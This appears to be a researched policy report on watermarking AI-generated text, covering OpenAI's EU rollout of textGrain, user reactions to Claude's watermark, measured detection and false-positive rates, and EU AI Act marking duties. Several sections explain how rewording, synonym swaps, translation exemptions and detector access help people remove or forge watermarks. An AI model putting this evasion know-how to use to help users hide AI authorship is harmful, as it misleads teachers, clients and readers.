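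Rijo notes that OpenAI has not named the "select" API models or said what makes ChatGPT or Codex text "eligible". An approved researcher who tests a passage and finds no mark therefore cannot tell whether ChatGPT had no part in it, later editing removed the mark, or the text was never eligible. The API terms also apply in the EU, so a European company's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model produces unmarked text unless the company chooses to have it marked.

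The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. It does not identify the user or reveal the conversation. Abu-Fadel notes that a newsroom or research unit could apply if it meets OpenAI's criteria. Staff had discussed a similar restricted release before 2024, but for educators and plagiarism-checking companies rather than the researchers and expert organisations named as recipients in this one.

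OpenAI had not solved the problems it described in 2024. It still says that people can easily rewrite, translate or edit text, and that a good result under ideal conditions "does not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use". The worry about stigma should apply especially in the EU, where many people write English as a second language, but OpenAI turned the watermark on there. These objections therefore did not prevent a release once the law required marking. Restricting who can use the detector partly addresses them, because teachers and employers without access cannot misuse its results.

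OpenAI's objections may still have been sincere, since a company can believe a watermark does more harm than good and still obey a law that requires one. The commercial position had also changed. The 2023 survey was about a watermark that a rival did not have, but by October 2026 Google and Anthropic were both marking text, so OpenAI risked less by doing the same. It still had some competitors that did not mark text. Hamamoto could not find xAI on the European Commission's list of companies that signed the code, or any xAI help page about a text watermark in its chatbot, Grok.

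OpenAI says the regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". According to Abu-Fadel, it has not said whether textGrain will eventually be on by default everywhere. It has also not said what result would decide the matter, so nobody outside the company can check whether the trial met its aims.

### Progress since October

The EU gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. OpenAI made its announcement eight weeks before that deadline and promised to bring the mark to ChatGPT and Codex in "the coming weeks". A month later, on 6 November, Hamamoto described the status as "EU-first, rolling out" and could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users. This is weak evidence of delay, because only people with access to the detector could check whether their own ChatGPT answers carry the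 mark. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own statements about the rollout, at least until an approved researcher publishes a test.

The detector was still not publicly available on the day of the deadline, when Byrne reported that AI companies were struggling to let people check text for the companies' marks.

OpenAI also said in October that it would add details to its technical report, again "in the coming weeks", and that it planned to release the textGrain technology as open source. It is unclear whether it has done either. Dao, Wu and colleagues reconstructed the detector, which suggests that the report already contained enough detail to reproduce the method and that OpenAI's own code was not yet available to them. Publishing the code would spare other researchers that work and show whether the reconstruction was faithful, but it would not give them OpenAI's key.

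## Surveys and experiments on whether marking costs a developer users

The belief that watermarks drive users away rests largely on a survey that OpenAI ran in April 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out. Later evidence includes a large test by Google, a week of angry posts about Claude, and experiments on how people judge others who use AI.

If a developer marks its text, users might leave because the text gets worse, because they fear that a teacher or client will find out they used AI, or because readers think less of AI-assisted work. Better engineering can fix the loss of quality. Fear of exposure depends on who can run the detector, and the developer has little influence over what readers think of AI-assisted work. Surveys and news reports often don't distinguish between these reasons.

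### The two surveys of April 2023

OpenAI commissioned a worldwide survey and also surveyed ChatGPT users, according to a Wall Street Journal summary quoted by Willison. Respondents to the worldwide survey supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69% believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations of using AI, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

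Many retellings of that last result leave out important details. The technology site BGR, for example, wrote that about a third of users "would stop using the chatbot" if OpenAI introduced the anti-cheating measures. According to the Journal, those users said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival didn't. The published results don't show how many people would cut back if every chatbot marked its text, which is closer to what EU law now requires.

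The two surveys don't contradict each other. A person can want a tool that catches other people's cheating and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't mark its text. That person might vote for a rule requiring every developer to mark its output, but stop using the first developer to do so without the others.

The 69% figure is hard to interpret. The respondents were talking about cheating detection in general, at a time when OpenAI's own error-prone classifier was online. The figure also doesn't measure how many false accusations they expected. Even a very good detector produces some false accusations if enough people use it, so a respondent could give this answer and still think a watermark worthwhile.

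Public accounts of the surveys leave out the number of respondents, the countries, the response rates and the full wording of the questions. "Four to one" could mean 80% in favour and 20% against, or 40% and 10% with half undecided. The users surveyed may also have been unusual, since the Journal's opening, which OODA Loop reproduces, calls them "loyal ChatGPT users". Such users might be slower than others to leave, or might mind a watermark more because they use the chatbot for more of their work. It is also unclear whether the survey explained what a watermark was. Someone who pictured a visible label on every page would have had more reason to object than someone who understood that readers would not see the watermark.

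### From "use less" to lost revenue

There are two reasons to think that fewer than 30% would have acted on their answer. Switching chatbots takes more time than answering a survey, and may mean accepting a worse model. The survey question also drew respondents' attention to the watermark, whereas an invisible mark is easy to forget in daily use. But the true share could also be higher than 30%, since people who hide their use of AI may not want to tell its maker that detection would bother them.

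Even if every respondent had done what they said they would, the effect on revenue could have been small. Suppose 30% of users cut their use by a fifth. Total use would fall by 6%, but subscription revenue wouldn't fall at all if they all kept a flat monthly subscription. If the same 30% left, and had been paying as much as everyone else, the developer would lose 30% of its revenue. Half of them would have to leave to produce the loss of 15 out of 100 in the earlier two-firm example. The published results don't show which of these cases is most likely.

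The survey is still reasonable evidence that a sizeable minority of users disliked the idea of marking in 2023, but it cannot be used to forecast how many would leave.

### Google's test of output quality

The best measurement concerns quality. Before Google permanently added SynthID-Text to Gemini, Dathathri and colleagues ran a live experiment on the chatbot. They sent a random fraction of users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses.

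As a share of all ratings, thumbs-up was 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and thumbs-down was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two differences should be equal in size because both are shares of the same ratings, so the mismatch is probably due to rounding. Users rate only some answers, but the test was large enough that this doesn't matter much. If users had rated one response in a hundred, there would have been about 200,000 ratings and a margin of error of less than half a percentage point.

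The researchers also ran a smaller controlled study and published the data. Gemma, a small model from Google, answered 3,000 questions with and without the watermark, and raters compared the answers side by side. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark slowed the model by 0.57%, or about 0.04 seconds over a 500-token answer.

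Other, less detailed assessments reached similar conclusions. The European Commission (2026) studied ways to mark text under the AI Act and concluded that they do not significantly lower text quality and cost little to run compared with the model itself. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but gives no figures.

In the setting Google tested, SynthID-Text makes separate responses somewhat more alike, a loss that ratings of single answers would probably not show. If two responses reach the same four words, the key makes the same next word more likely in both. A person who asks for one email would never notice, but someone who repeats a request for a slogan 20 times might get less variety.

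The live test also can't show whether users stay. Google randomised queries rather than people, so the same person could have received both watermarked and unwatermarked answers, and the researchers had no watermarked group whose departures they could count. The paper doesn't describe telling users about the experiment, and people who don't know about a watermark can't leave because of it. The test does show that this kind of watermark, at this setting, needn't make the product worse. If users leave a developer that uses it, they are more likely to leave because of what they know or fear about the mark. The result may not apply to OpenAI's textGrain or to SynthID-Text's stronger setting.

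### The cancellations of August 2026

Anthropic announced a watermark in August 2026. Within days, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions and gave the watermark as a reason, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026). Business Insider interviewed four people who said they had cancelled, and some users provided confirmation.

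Their reasons mainly concerned the mark itself, not the quality of Claude's writing. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, worried that Claude might leave a mark on original work it had only translated or spell-checked, which could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in Czechia, feared disputes over who had written code for clients, or even contractual penalties. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in Georgia, objected to a mark on documents that Claude had merely revised. All three had subscribed to Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month, so each was worth more to Anthropic than a typical subscriber.

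Two other cases are less clear. Stevan Bogosavljević, a software engineer in Montenegro, had already cancelled in July over service quality and access to Anthropic's best models, and said the watermark confirmed his decision. Santiago Alessandro Rivera Martínez, who founded a digital agency, was mainly worried about depending on a single supplier that could change its terms. That complaint would apply to many product changes unrelated to detection.

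Some of these users were planning to switch developers, as the 2023 survey described. Villarroya was moving to Cursor, a programming tool, and to Grok, whose developer hasn't been found among the signatories of the EU code. Rajtmajer had begun to look at Chinese providers. In its explanation of the watermark, published the same week, Anthropic stressed that other major developers will mark their text too, which would give users less reason to leave.

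The explanation also addresses the fear of exposure, with mixed success. A light proofread changes so few words that the watermark may be too faint to detect, so Villarroya's worry about spell-checking was probably overstated. The worry about translation was justified, because Claude chooses every word of a translation. Anthropic also promises that nobody can trace a watermark to a particular user or chat. This helps an anonymous author, but not a freelancer whose client already knows who sent the report.

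According to 凤凰网, Anthropic planned a free detection service for users and third parties, so users had reason to expect that clients would be able to check their text. So far only eligible organisations can use the detector, though Anthropic says on its help page that it plans to widen access. The August protests were partly about a more open detector than the one Anthropic has provided. A developer that opened its detector to everyone might face a similar reaction from users whose clients and teachers could then check their text.

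### How many users left

Dozens of posts are weak evidence of a large loss. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* suggests that the cancellations might be "a blip" or less, because people regularly complain about AI companies on X and announce that they are leaving. Some who cancelled also cited an unrelated newspaper article about the past business practices of the chief executive's wife. Others admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to detect AI-generated work, which is direct evidence that fear of exposure motivates some paying customers.

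Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) repeats the statement but adds that the episode shows how a change made to comply with a law can alter what customers think they can use a product for. The coverage includes no independent count of cancellations to check the company's claim against.

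The claim is plausible, but it is compatible with a small loss of subscribers. If a service has a million subscribers and 5% cancel in an ordinary month, it has more than 11,000 cancellations a week, and a few hundred more because of a watermark would be hard to detect. The statement also came within a week of the announcement. It couldn't cover annual subscribers who might not renew, businesses that take months to change supplier, or people who would have subscribed and now won't. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025, and a week of posts by individuals is weak evidence of how those businesses will respond.

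### What people think of disclosed AI use

Experiments have measured the loss of esteem more directly, though they concern disclosure in general, not watermarks. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and participants who judged AI users did see them that way. The penalty also affected assessments of job candidates.

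Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* and found that participants trusted people less if they disclosed using AI than if they didn't, even when disclosure was compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. A teacher or client who gets a positive result from a detector exposes the user in this way, which gives users of a marked model some reason to disclose first.

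These studies make the users' worries look reasonable, but they measure the penalty to the user. Whether the developer then loses a customer depends on what the user does next, which neither study measured. The user might disclose and accept the penalty, edit the text more heavily, switch to an unmarked model, or carry on because nobody is likely to run a check. The participants also judged people whose AI use they knew about. An invisible watermark doesn't reveal AI use to a reader until somebody runs a detector and tells the reader the result.

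Publishing platforms could increase the penalty. Axios reports that LinkedIn was testing a button for posts that seem like "AI slop", that Substack had built in Pangram's detector, and that Snap had stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. A writer who switches to a chatbot that doesn't mark its output may therefore still face a label or a smaller audience, and users gain less from switching as more platforms adopt such tools.

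### Usage data that could show a loss

Outsiders can sometimes track subscriptions without a company's help. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising* reports an analysis from March 2026, before the watermark, by the research company Indagari. Indagari examined billions of anonymised card payments by about 28 million US consumers and found record growth in paid Claude subscriptions. An Anthropic spokesperson said these had more than doubled that year. Researchers could use the same data for the months around August to test the claim about cancellations, although the data exclude free users and business contracts.

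Fast growth would make a small loss of subscribers hard to detect. Subscriptions that double in three months grow by about 26% a month. If a watermark drove away 3% of subscribers, growth that month would still be about 22%, and an analyst could easily attribute the dip to a rival's new model or the school holidays. Because Anthropic introduced the watermark worldwide, analysts also can't compare against a country without it.

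OpenAI's rollout allows a better comparison, because it marks ChatGPT text by default in the EU and not elsewhere. Suppose subscriptions grew at the same rate inside and outside the EU before the rollout, then grew by 2% inside and 5% outside after it. The watermark would be one possible explanation for the gap, but analysts would have to rule out differences in prices, competitors and other regulations. A gradual rollout also makes it harder to choose a date to measure from. The result would apply only to a watermark with a restricted detector, and might greatly understate what OpenAI would lose if every teacher could check an essay.

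Business customers could provide a different kind of evidence. OpenAI lets its API customers decide whether to use the watermark, as Abu-Fadel notes, so the share that switch it on would partly reflect what they prefer. But many customers never change a default setting, and some in the EU may switch the watermark on because they have marking duties of their own. A low share outside the EU could mean that customers dislike the mark, or only that they have never looked at the setting. OpenAI could separate these two explanations by asking a random group of new customers to choose either option when they sign up.

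## Measurements of how well text watermarks work, and what open access would risk

OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Watermarking specialists more often warn that an open detector would help people remove or forge watermarks. There are now measurements relevant to both concerns, but most come from companies that have their own watermarks.

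### How a detector reaches a verdict

The detector for SynthID-Text averages its 0-or-1 scores, which come to about 0.5 in text written without the key. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a science blog, gives the test statistic:

*z* = (average score − 0.5) / √(1/(4*mn*))

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *m* is the number of tournament rounds. The denominator is the amount by which chance typically shifts the average, so *z* is the distance between the text's average and 0.5, measured in those typical shifts. Unmarked text scores above 2.33 in about 1 in 100 passages and above 3.09 in about 1 in 1,000, so a developer that wants a false positive rate of 1% sets the threshold at 2.33.

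Suppose there is one round and the watermark raises the average from 0.5 to 0.55. Then *z* is typically 1 for 100 tokens, 2 for 400 and 3 for 900, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text. If the context determines half of the words, the increase shrinks to 0.025, and the passage must be four times as long to reach the same *z*.

In an interview with 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, explained how a key affects a single word. In Li's example, a model that has written "the weather today is very…" is equally likely to continue with "warm" or "cold". Some keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and an equal number lower it to 30%.

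Entropy is a measure, in bits, of how open such a choice is. The even choice has 1 bit of entropy and the 70:30 choice has about 0.88. The difference, 0.12 bits, is the average evidence that the key holder gains from this word. Evidence of 100 to 1 in favour of a watermark is 6.6 bits, which would take about 56 such words to collect.

Meta's paper *TextSeal2* explains that a watermark that leaves the model's average word probabilities unchanged can't get more evidence from a word than the entropy it removes. When a model is 99% sure of the next word, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, so even a watermark that used all of it would provide less evidence than it could from a choice between two plausible words, such as "warm" and "cold". Many steps in a proof or a program are similarly predictable.

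### OpenAI's figures for textGrain

OpenAI set its detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. According to Rijo, the detector then found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). For mathematics, OpenAI said only that the detection rates were "substantially lower".

Editing did more damage than shortening. In OpenAI's test on 400-token texts, as 樊 reports it, the detection rate fell from 92% before any editing to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words and 17% when they replaced 25%. The drop is steep because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. In a scheme that uses the previous four tokens, as SynthID-Text does, changing one token spoils its own score and those of the next four. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of the scores remain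 intact (0.75 to the fifth power).

The 17% detection rate is for about 300 words, though, and most essays are longer. If evidence grows with length as in the formula above, a 1,500-word essay edited to the same degree would be detected about three-quarters of the time. This is a rough extrapolation from a single result, and real essays vary more than the formula assumes, but 17% is the wrong rate to assume for a term paper.

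The internal documents behind the Wall Street Journal's 2024 story gave a much higher figure, 99.9%, for OpenAI's earlier watermark when ChatGPT had written enough new text. This is compatible with the 2026 results, because "enough" may mean more than 300 words. Extending OpenAI's psychology figures with the same formula gives 99.9% at around 500 words of unedited text, and passages with little freedom of wording would need more. The older watermark may also have been stronger. If it followed Aaronson's scheme, the key fully determined each choice of word, whereas textGrain deliberately leaves some randomness so that repeated answers differ. A company could therefore accurately quote either 99.9% or 17% for its watermarks, so a detection rate means little without the text's length, its subject and how much it was edited.

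Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out mathematically what that extra randomness costs. They work at the University of Pennsylvania, as Li did at the time of the interview. Their model is a text of *n* tokens in which a share *n*^−*p* still carries the mark after editing, and in which the chance that the next word is not the model's favourite is about *n*^−*q*. A larger *p* means heavier editing, and a larger *q* means more constrained wording. As texts grow long, a detector can find textGrain only if

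*p* + *q* < 1/2,

while for Aaronson's scheme the condition is 2*p* + *q* < 1.

For a text of 10,000 tokens with *q* = 0.4, where the model is about 97.5% sure of each word, detecting textGrain requires roughly 40% of the tokens to keep their mark, compared with about 6% for the older scheme. The theory ignores constant factors, so these percentages only illustrate the gap. The two conditions are the same where wording is free (*q* = 0), so the penalty falls on constrained text such as mathematics. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace this penalty to one feature of textGrain's construction, not to the aim of preserving randomness. They also propose a detector whose miss rate falls faster with text length than that of OpenAI's detector. OpenAI could therefore improve its detection rate without changing the watermark, and any published rate applies only to a particular version of the detector.

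### Tests by rival developers

Meta's researchers tested SynthID-Text and textGrain on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They allowed a false positive rate of 0.1% and adjusted the two methods so that their answers were equally varied. Both methods detected 89% of watermarked 200-token answers, with margins of error of three to four percentage points.

OpenAI reported a lower figure for textGrain at that length, about 80%, even though it allowed ten times as many false positives. Google's figure for SynthID-Text was also lower, with Dathathri and colleagues detecting about 85% of 400-token answers from one of the company's Gemma models at a 1% false positive rate. The model, the questions and the strength setting all affect how much choice of words a watermark has to work with, so each method's detection rate varies with them.

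Meta's most useful result is that speculative decoding, a common way to generate text faster, can make watermarks harder to detect. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts them or replaces some. The replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, and in many schemes they lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. With speculative decoding, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain in the versions Meta tested. OpenAI's own method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding brought detection back up to 84%, but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. A developer with a very large number of users has a reason to prefer the faster version, and users would see no difference in the text.

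Each company's method does well in its own comparison. OpenAI said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the alternatives it tried, but according to Rijo its documents give no figures for this. Meta's TextSeal2 detected 91% of 200-token answers normally and 89% with speculative decoding. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026) reports 91–95% for its own method on 256-token texts at a 0.1% false positive rate, ahead of SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. A company that finds a rival ahead will usually keep working before it publishes, so such results can arise without dishonesty. But a buyer or regulator can't use them to rank the methods.

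Meta and Mistral tested the published methods on open models using their own keys, not the watermarks that people encounter. Anthropic says only that it uses a version of SynthID-Text, and Blopig points out that the company hasn't disclosed the settings. The 89% and the 50% could both be far from the rate for Claude.

### What a flag is worth

When a detector flags a student's essay, the probability that the essay is watermarked depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all checked essays that are watermarked.

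Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If 200 essays are watermarked, the detector correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 800. If only 20 are watermarked, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than a third of the flagged students were flagged by mistake. The table adds three variations on the second case.

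| Marked essays in 1,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 1% | 160 | 8 | 95% |
| 20 | 80% | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 80% | 3% | 16 | 29 | 35% |
| 20 | 17% | 1% | 3 | 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 53% | 0.1% | 11 | 1 | 92% |

The 3% row matters because OpenAI's 1% is a target. Dao and colleagues found that deployed watermarking methods often miss their advertised rates, and missing by two percentage points would make most flags wrong here. The 17% row shows the result if every student who used ChatGPT heavily edited a short text.

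In the last row, the developer has chosen a stricter threshold. The 53% is an estimate from applying the formula above to OpenAI's 80%. The detector misses nearly half of the marked essays, but it falsely flags about one student instead of ten. A developer can therefore reduce false accusations by raising the threshold, and it would lose fewer correct detections if the essays were longer.

Even a correct flag proves less than many readers would assume. Qi Pang, a doctoral student who studied attacks on watermarks, warns in Carnegie Mellon University's *Watermarked LLMs Offer Benefits, but Leading Strategies Come With Tradeoffs* that a flag shows only that a large portion of the tokens probably came from the model. 樊 recommends that schools and publishers use a result only as a reason for a person to look further, and take particular care with short or mathematical texts. A clean result doesn't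 prove that a text is unmarked either, since with 200 marked essays, 40 of the 832 that pass would still carry a mark.

### Help for people who remove marks

An open detector would let people check whether they had edited a text enough to escape detection. Li told 樊 that unlimited access would in effect give people a tool for removing watermarks, and that even a wider release would need limits on who may use the detector and how often. The researchers at Carnegie Mellon had raised the same concern in 2024. They suggested adding random noise to the detector's scores, but thought people might still get around it with enough queries, so they also advised developers to consider limiting the number of queries.

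In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector would help attackers. They compared attackers who had no detector, attackers whose detector answered only yes or no, and attackers who could see the score of every token. The texts came from an open model and averaged about 360 tokens.

Rewording by another model removed the watermark from most texts even when the attacker had no access to a detector. Access to a detector that answered only yes or no raised the success rate by at most about ten percentage points and let attackers change the text slightly less. Access to every token's score made removal by rewording almost certain. A precise overall score revealed nearly as much, because an attacker could use it to work out the individual token scores.

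OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark, and detectors of that kind helped attackers least. Milis and colleagues did not test OpenAI's detector. They also have some stake in the results, because several of them work at Meta on TextSeal, which they propose to adapt so that part of its key can be public. Still, their results make it hard to argue that a yes-or-no detector would ruin a watermark that rewording already defeats.

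The better argument for restricting access is that a public detector could prompt casual users to remove the watermark. Li thinks textGrain works mainly against people who paste a model's answer without changing it. A student like that might never think of rewording an essay, but would do so if a free website reported a watermark the night before the deadline. Limiting the number of queries would not help much, since the student has only one essay to check. The attackers in Milis and colleagues' experiments were all trying to remove the watermark from the start, so the results cannot show how many casual users would begin doing so if they had a public detector. This risk is a reason for a developer to withhold the detector from students, but not from their teachers.

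### Marks that blame a model falsely

Forgery is the opposite attack, in which someone makes a text appear to come from a model that did not write it, perhaps to embarrass the developer with a defamatory passage. *DHMark* (2026) distinguishes detecting a mark from verifying its origin, and explains that if the public information needed to find a mark also lets people create one, a positive result no longer proves that the developer's model wrote the text.

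*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) weighs the benefit of a public key against the risks. With such a key, nobody would have to trust a developer's word that a text came from its model. But outsiders might learn to copy the watermark and spread marked text that damages the developer's reputation. A public key also would not stop the developer from favouring selected customers by selling them unmarked text.

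In Milis and colleagues' tests, attackers who saw only a detector's yes-or-no answer succeeded in forging watermarks hardly more often than chance. Attackers who could see every token's score often succeeded against some watermarks. Milis and colleagues conclude that developers should not release a fully transparent detector. For the methods now in use, these results are a good reason to keep the full key and the detailed scores secret.

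Secrecy does not prevent every forgery, however. If a watermark survives editing, it also survives edits that make a harmless answer false or abusive, and the altered text still tests positive. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) compares watermarks, metadata, logs and other techniques against the AI Act's requirements. Puccetti, an independent expert, completed the study for the European Commission in January 2026, before textGrain came out. The study found that, across the field, techniques that withstand editing are open to forgery, while those that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove. No single technique met every requirement, and combining a watermark with metadata did not fully solve the problem, since an attacker can delete the metadata and then alter the text.

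### Restricted access and published error rates

The risk of forgery justifies keeping keys and scores secret, and the risk of removal justifies some limits on who can ask for a verdict. The reasons OpenAI gives are instead missed marks and false positives, which make a detector less useful and easier to misread. People can allow for these errors only if they know how common they are, and approved researchers need that information as much as the public does.

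OpenAI's treatment of images and audio makes its explanation look incomplete. Its May 2026 announcement and later updates describe a public tool that checks both kinds of file for OpenAI's marks, and an API that lets other businesses run checks in their own products. Those detectors could also miss marks or help someone test an altered file. Text is easy to rewrite, which is a good reason to expect more missed marks, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI lets the public see an uncertain answer about a picture and not about a paragraph.

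Publishing error rates would help attackers little. OpenAI has already disclosed how much detection drops when synonyms replace a quarter of the words, which is more useful to an evader than the false positive rate on human essays. Readers most need the figures that are still missing, such as percentages for mathematics and code, results for essays of ordinary length, and rates for languages other than English. Li told 樊 that settings tuned on English cannot simply be reused for Chinese, so a rate measured in one language is a poor guide to the rate in another.

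The detector's false positive rate with the real key is especially easy to check without exposing the key. An outside tester could send the developer 100,000 essays that people wrote before chatbots existed and ask only how many the detector flagged. If the true rate is 1%, the count should be close to 1,000. The tester would have to trust the developer's count or watch the test run, but an attacker could learn almost nothing useful from the total.

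## What the laws require, and what they leave to the developer

A developer can refuse to let outsiders measure its detector's errors unless a law gives someone the right to require it. The European Union, California and China now all require developers to mark generated content, although California's law does not cover text. All three have stricter rules on marking output than on how well others can detect the marks.

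### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers a system in the EU for generating audio, images, video or text. The company must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Its methods must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

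The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detectability as separate duties, so a company that marks its output but provides no means of finding the mark does not comply. The Commission also expects companies to make detection available to anyone who may come across the content. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national regulators to use the guidelines as their main reference.

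The duty began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm. That transition has ended, so the duty now covers older systems too. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, Jarovsky (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

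Such a fine may be too small to deter a company that expects to lose many users. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that earned 100 gained 13 by leaving its text unmarked while its rival obeyed. A fine of 3 would not deter that firm even if it were certain to pay. If a fifth of its business were in the EU, it would gain 2.6 there, and the fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 87%.

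However, regulators can do more than impose fines. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) reports that Poland's new AI office, which opened on 28 October, can inspect companies and order them to correct a fault or take a system out of use. A large developer that had to withdraw its system from a whole country would lose all its customers there, including those who don't mind a watermark.

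The Commission doesn't require companies to mark source code, single words or captions. It also exempts translations and corrections to spelling and grammar, which it counts as minor changes. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change a text's style and meaning. Two of the Claude subscribers who cancelled in August were worried about marks on code and translations, which EU law doesn't require.

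The exemption for translations may also let people get around the rule. A student could ask a chatbot for an essay in Spanish and then for an English translation, which the developer apparently need not mark. A developer could close this gap by marking translations anyway, but it would then also mark translations of text that people wrote themselves.

The duty to mark AI output falls on the company that puts its name on the finished product. A European business that sells a chatbot built on another developer's model may rely on that developer's watermark, but it has to answer to the regulator if the watermark is missing or inadequate. This helps explain how OpenAI can leave its watermark off by default for API customers in the EU. OpenAI still holds the key and decides how well the watermark works.

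### What signatories of the EU Code must do

The Act lists four qualities that a marking system must have, but gives no test for any of them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* supplies some of the detail. Six independent experts led the drafting after consulting more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026.

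Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it, while companies that don't sign will have to justify their own measures, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. Signing isn't conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) uses "will" for what a signatory must do and "encouraged" or "may" for what it can choose to do. This wording largely determines how much control a developer keeps over each decision.

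Signatories commit to watermarking free-form text (plain text outside a file such as a PDF) if it is longer than 200 tokens. Such text needs only a watermark, while a PDF or Word document also needs signed metadata.

The Code exempts "very short text", which in practice means text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Detectors need a certain length of text, but many product reviews, social media posts and public comments are shorter than 200 tokens. Someone who generates thousands of fake reviews may therefore never produce one that the Code requires a developer to watermark.

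The Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Signatories must achieve "a high level of reliability" and measure their error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects. Their watermarks should survive synonym replacement, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, but only "to the extent technically feasible". OpenAI detects 17% of short texts after a user replaces a quarter of the words, which might or might not meet these requirements.

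A regulator would need a benchmark to judge that rate too low. The Commission defines the state of the art as what the field accepts as good practice, which need not include the latest research. The more accurate detector that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proposed for textGrain would probably not count until others had adopted it. If all the large developers used weak watermarks, their practice would help set the standard regulators judge them by. But the Commission requires companies to keep adapting as the technology improves, so a single developer with a much better method could raise the standard for the rest.

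Signatories must provide a detector free of charge, though companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Signatories must generally open the detector to the public if the public may see the content. Measure 2.1.2 makes an exception for detectors of watermarks in free-form text, because they are less reliable and may mislead people. Signatories may limit access to these detectors to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". These users include regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, civil society groups, and educational and research organisations, and signatories must grant them access, subject to safeguards.

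A school could therefore ask for access under the Code, but a parent, a freelance editor or a student accused of cheating could not. The Code does require detectors to provide, on request, a digitally signed record of each result. An accused student could use a copy to prove what the detector reported about a text, but the record would not show whether the detector was right.

The restriction must be "limited in time", but it has no fixed end date and lasts until better detectors for free-form text have become the state of the art. This gives developers a mixed incentive, since a company that improves its detector also weakens its grounds for keeping it private. A fixed date would avoid the problem but might force companies to open access to detectors that still misclassify human writing as AI-generated. The AI Office, which oversees the Code for the Commission, will review it at least every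 two years and could tighten the rule then.

A developer may retire a detector if it provides a replacement that works at least as well and can still read the old marks. If it withdraws one without a replacement, measure 2.1.4 requires it to give the detector to the authorities, under confidentiality. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023, nobody outside the company could keep using it. If a signatory withdrew a watermark detector without a replacement today, the authorities could still check old text, but teachers and editors would lose access.

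**Checking several developers at once.** Measure 3.4 requires signatories to make it easier, by 2 February 2027, to check a text for different developers' marks. They can adopt a common way to send queries, put a public signpost in the content that names the right detector, build a shared detector, or use another equally effective solution. Each developer can still keep its own key. The measure also leaves the restriction on text detectors in place, so a member of the public might learn which company to ask but still get no answer.

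Signatories must test their systems before launch and regularly afterwards. Until recognised benchmarks exist, measure 4.2 lets them use their own benchmarks, along with industry best practice. They "may" involve independent experts but don't have to. A developer can therefore choose the test texts, the edits made to them and the definition of success, and then report that its watermark passed.

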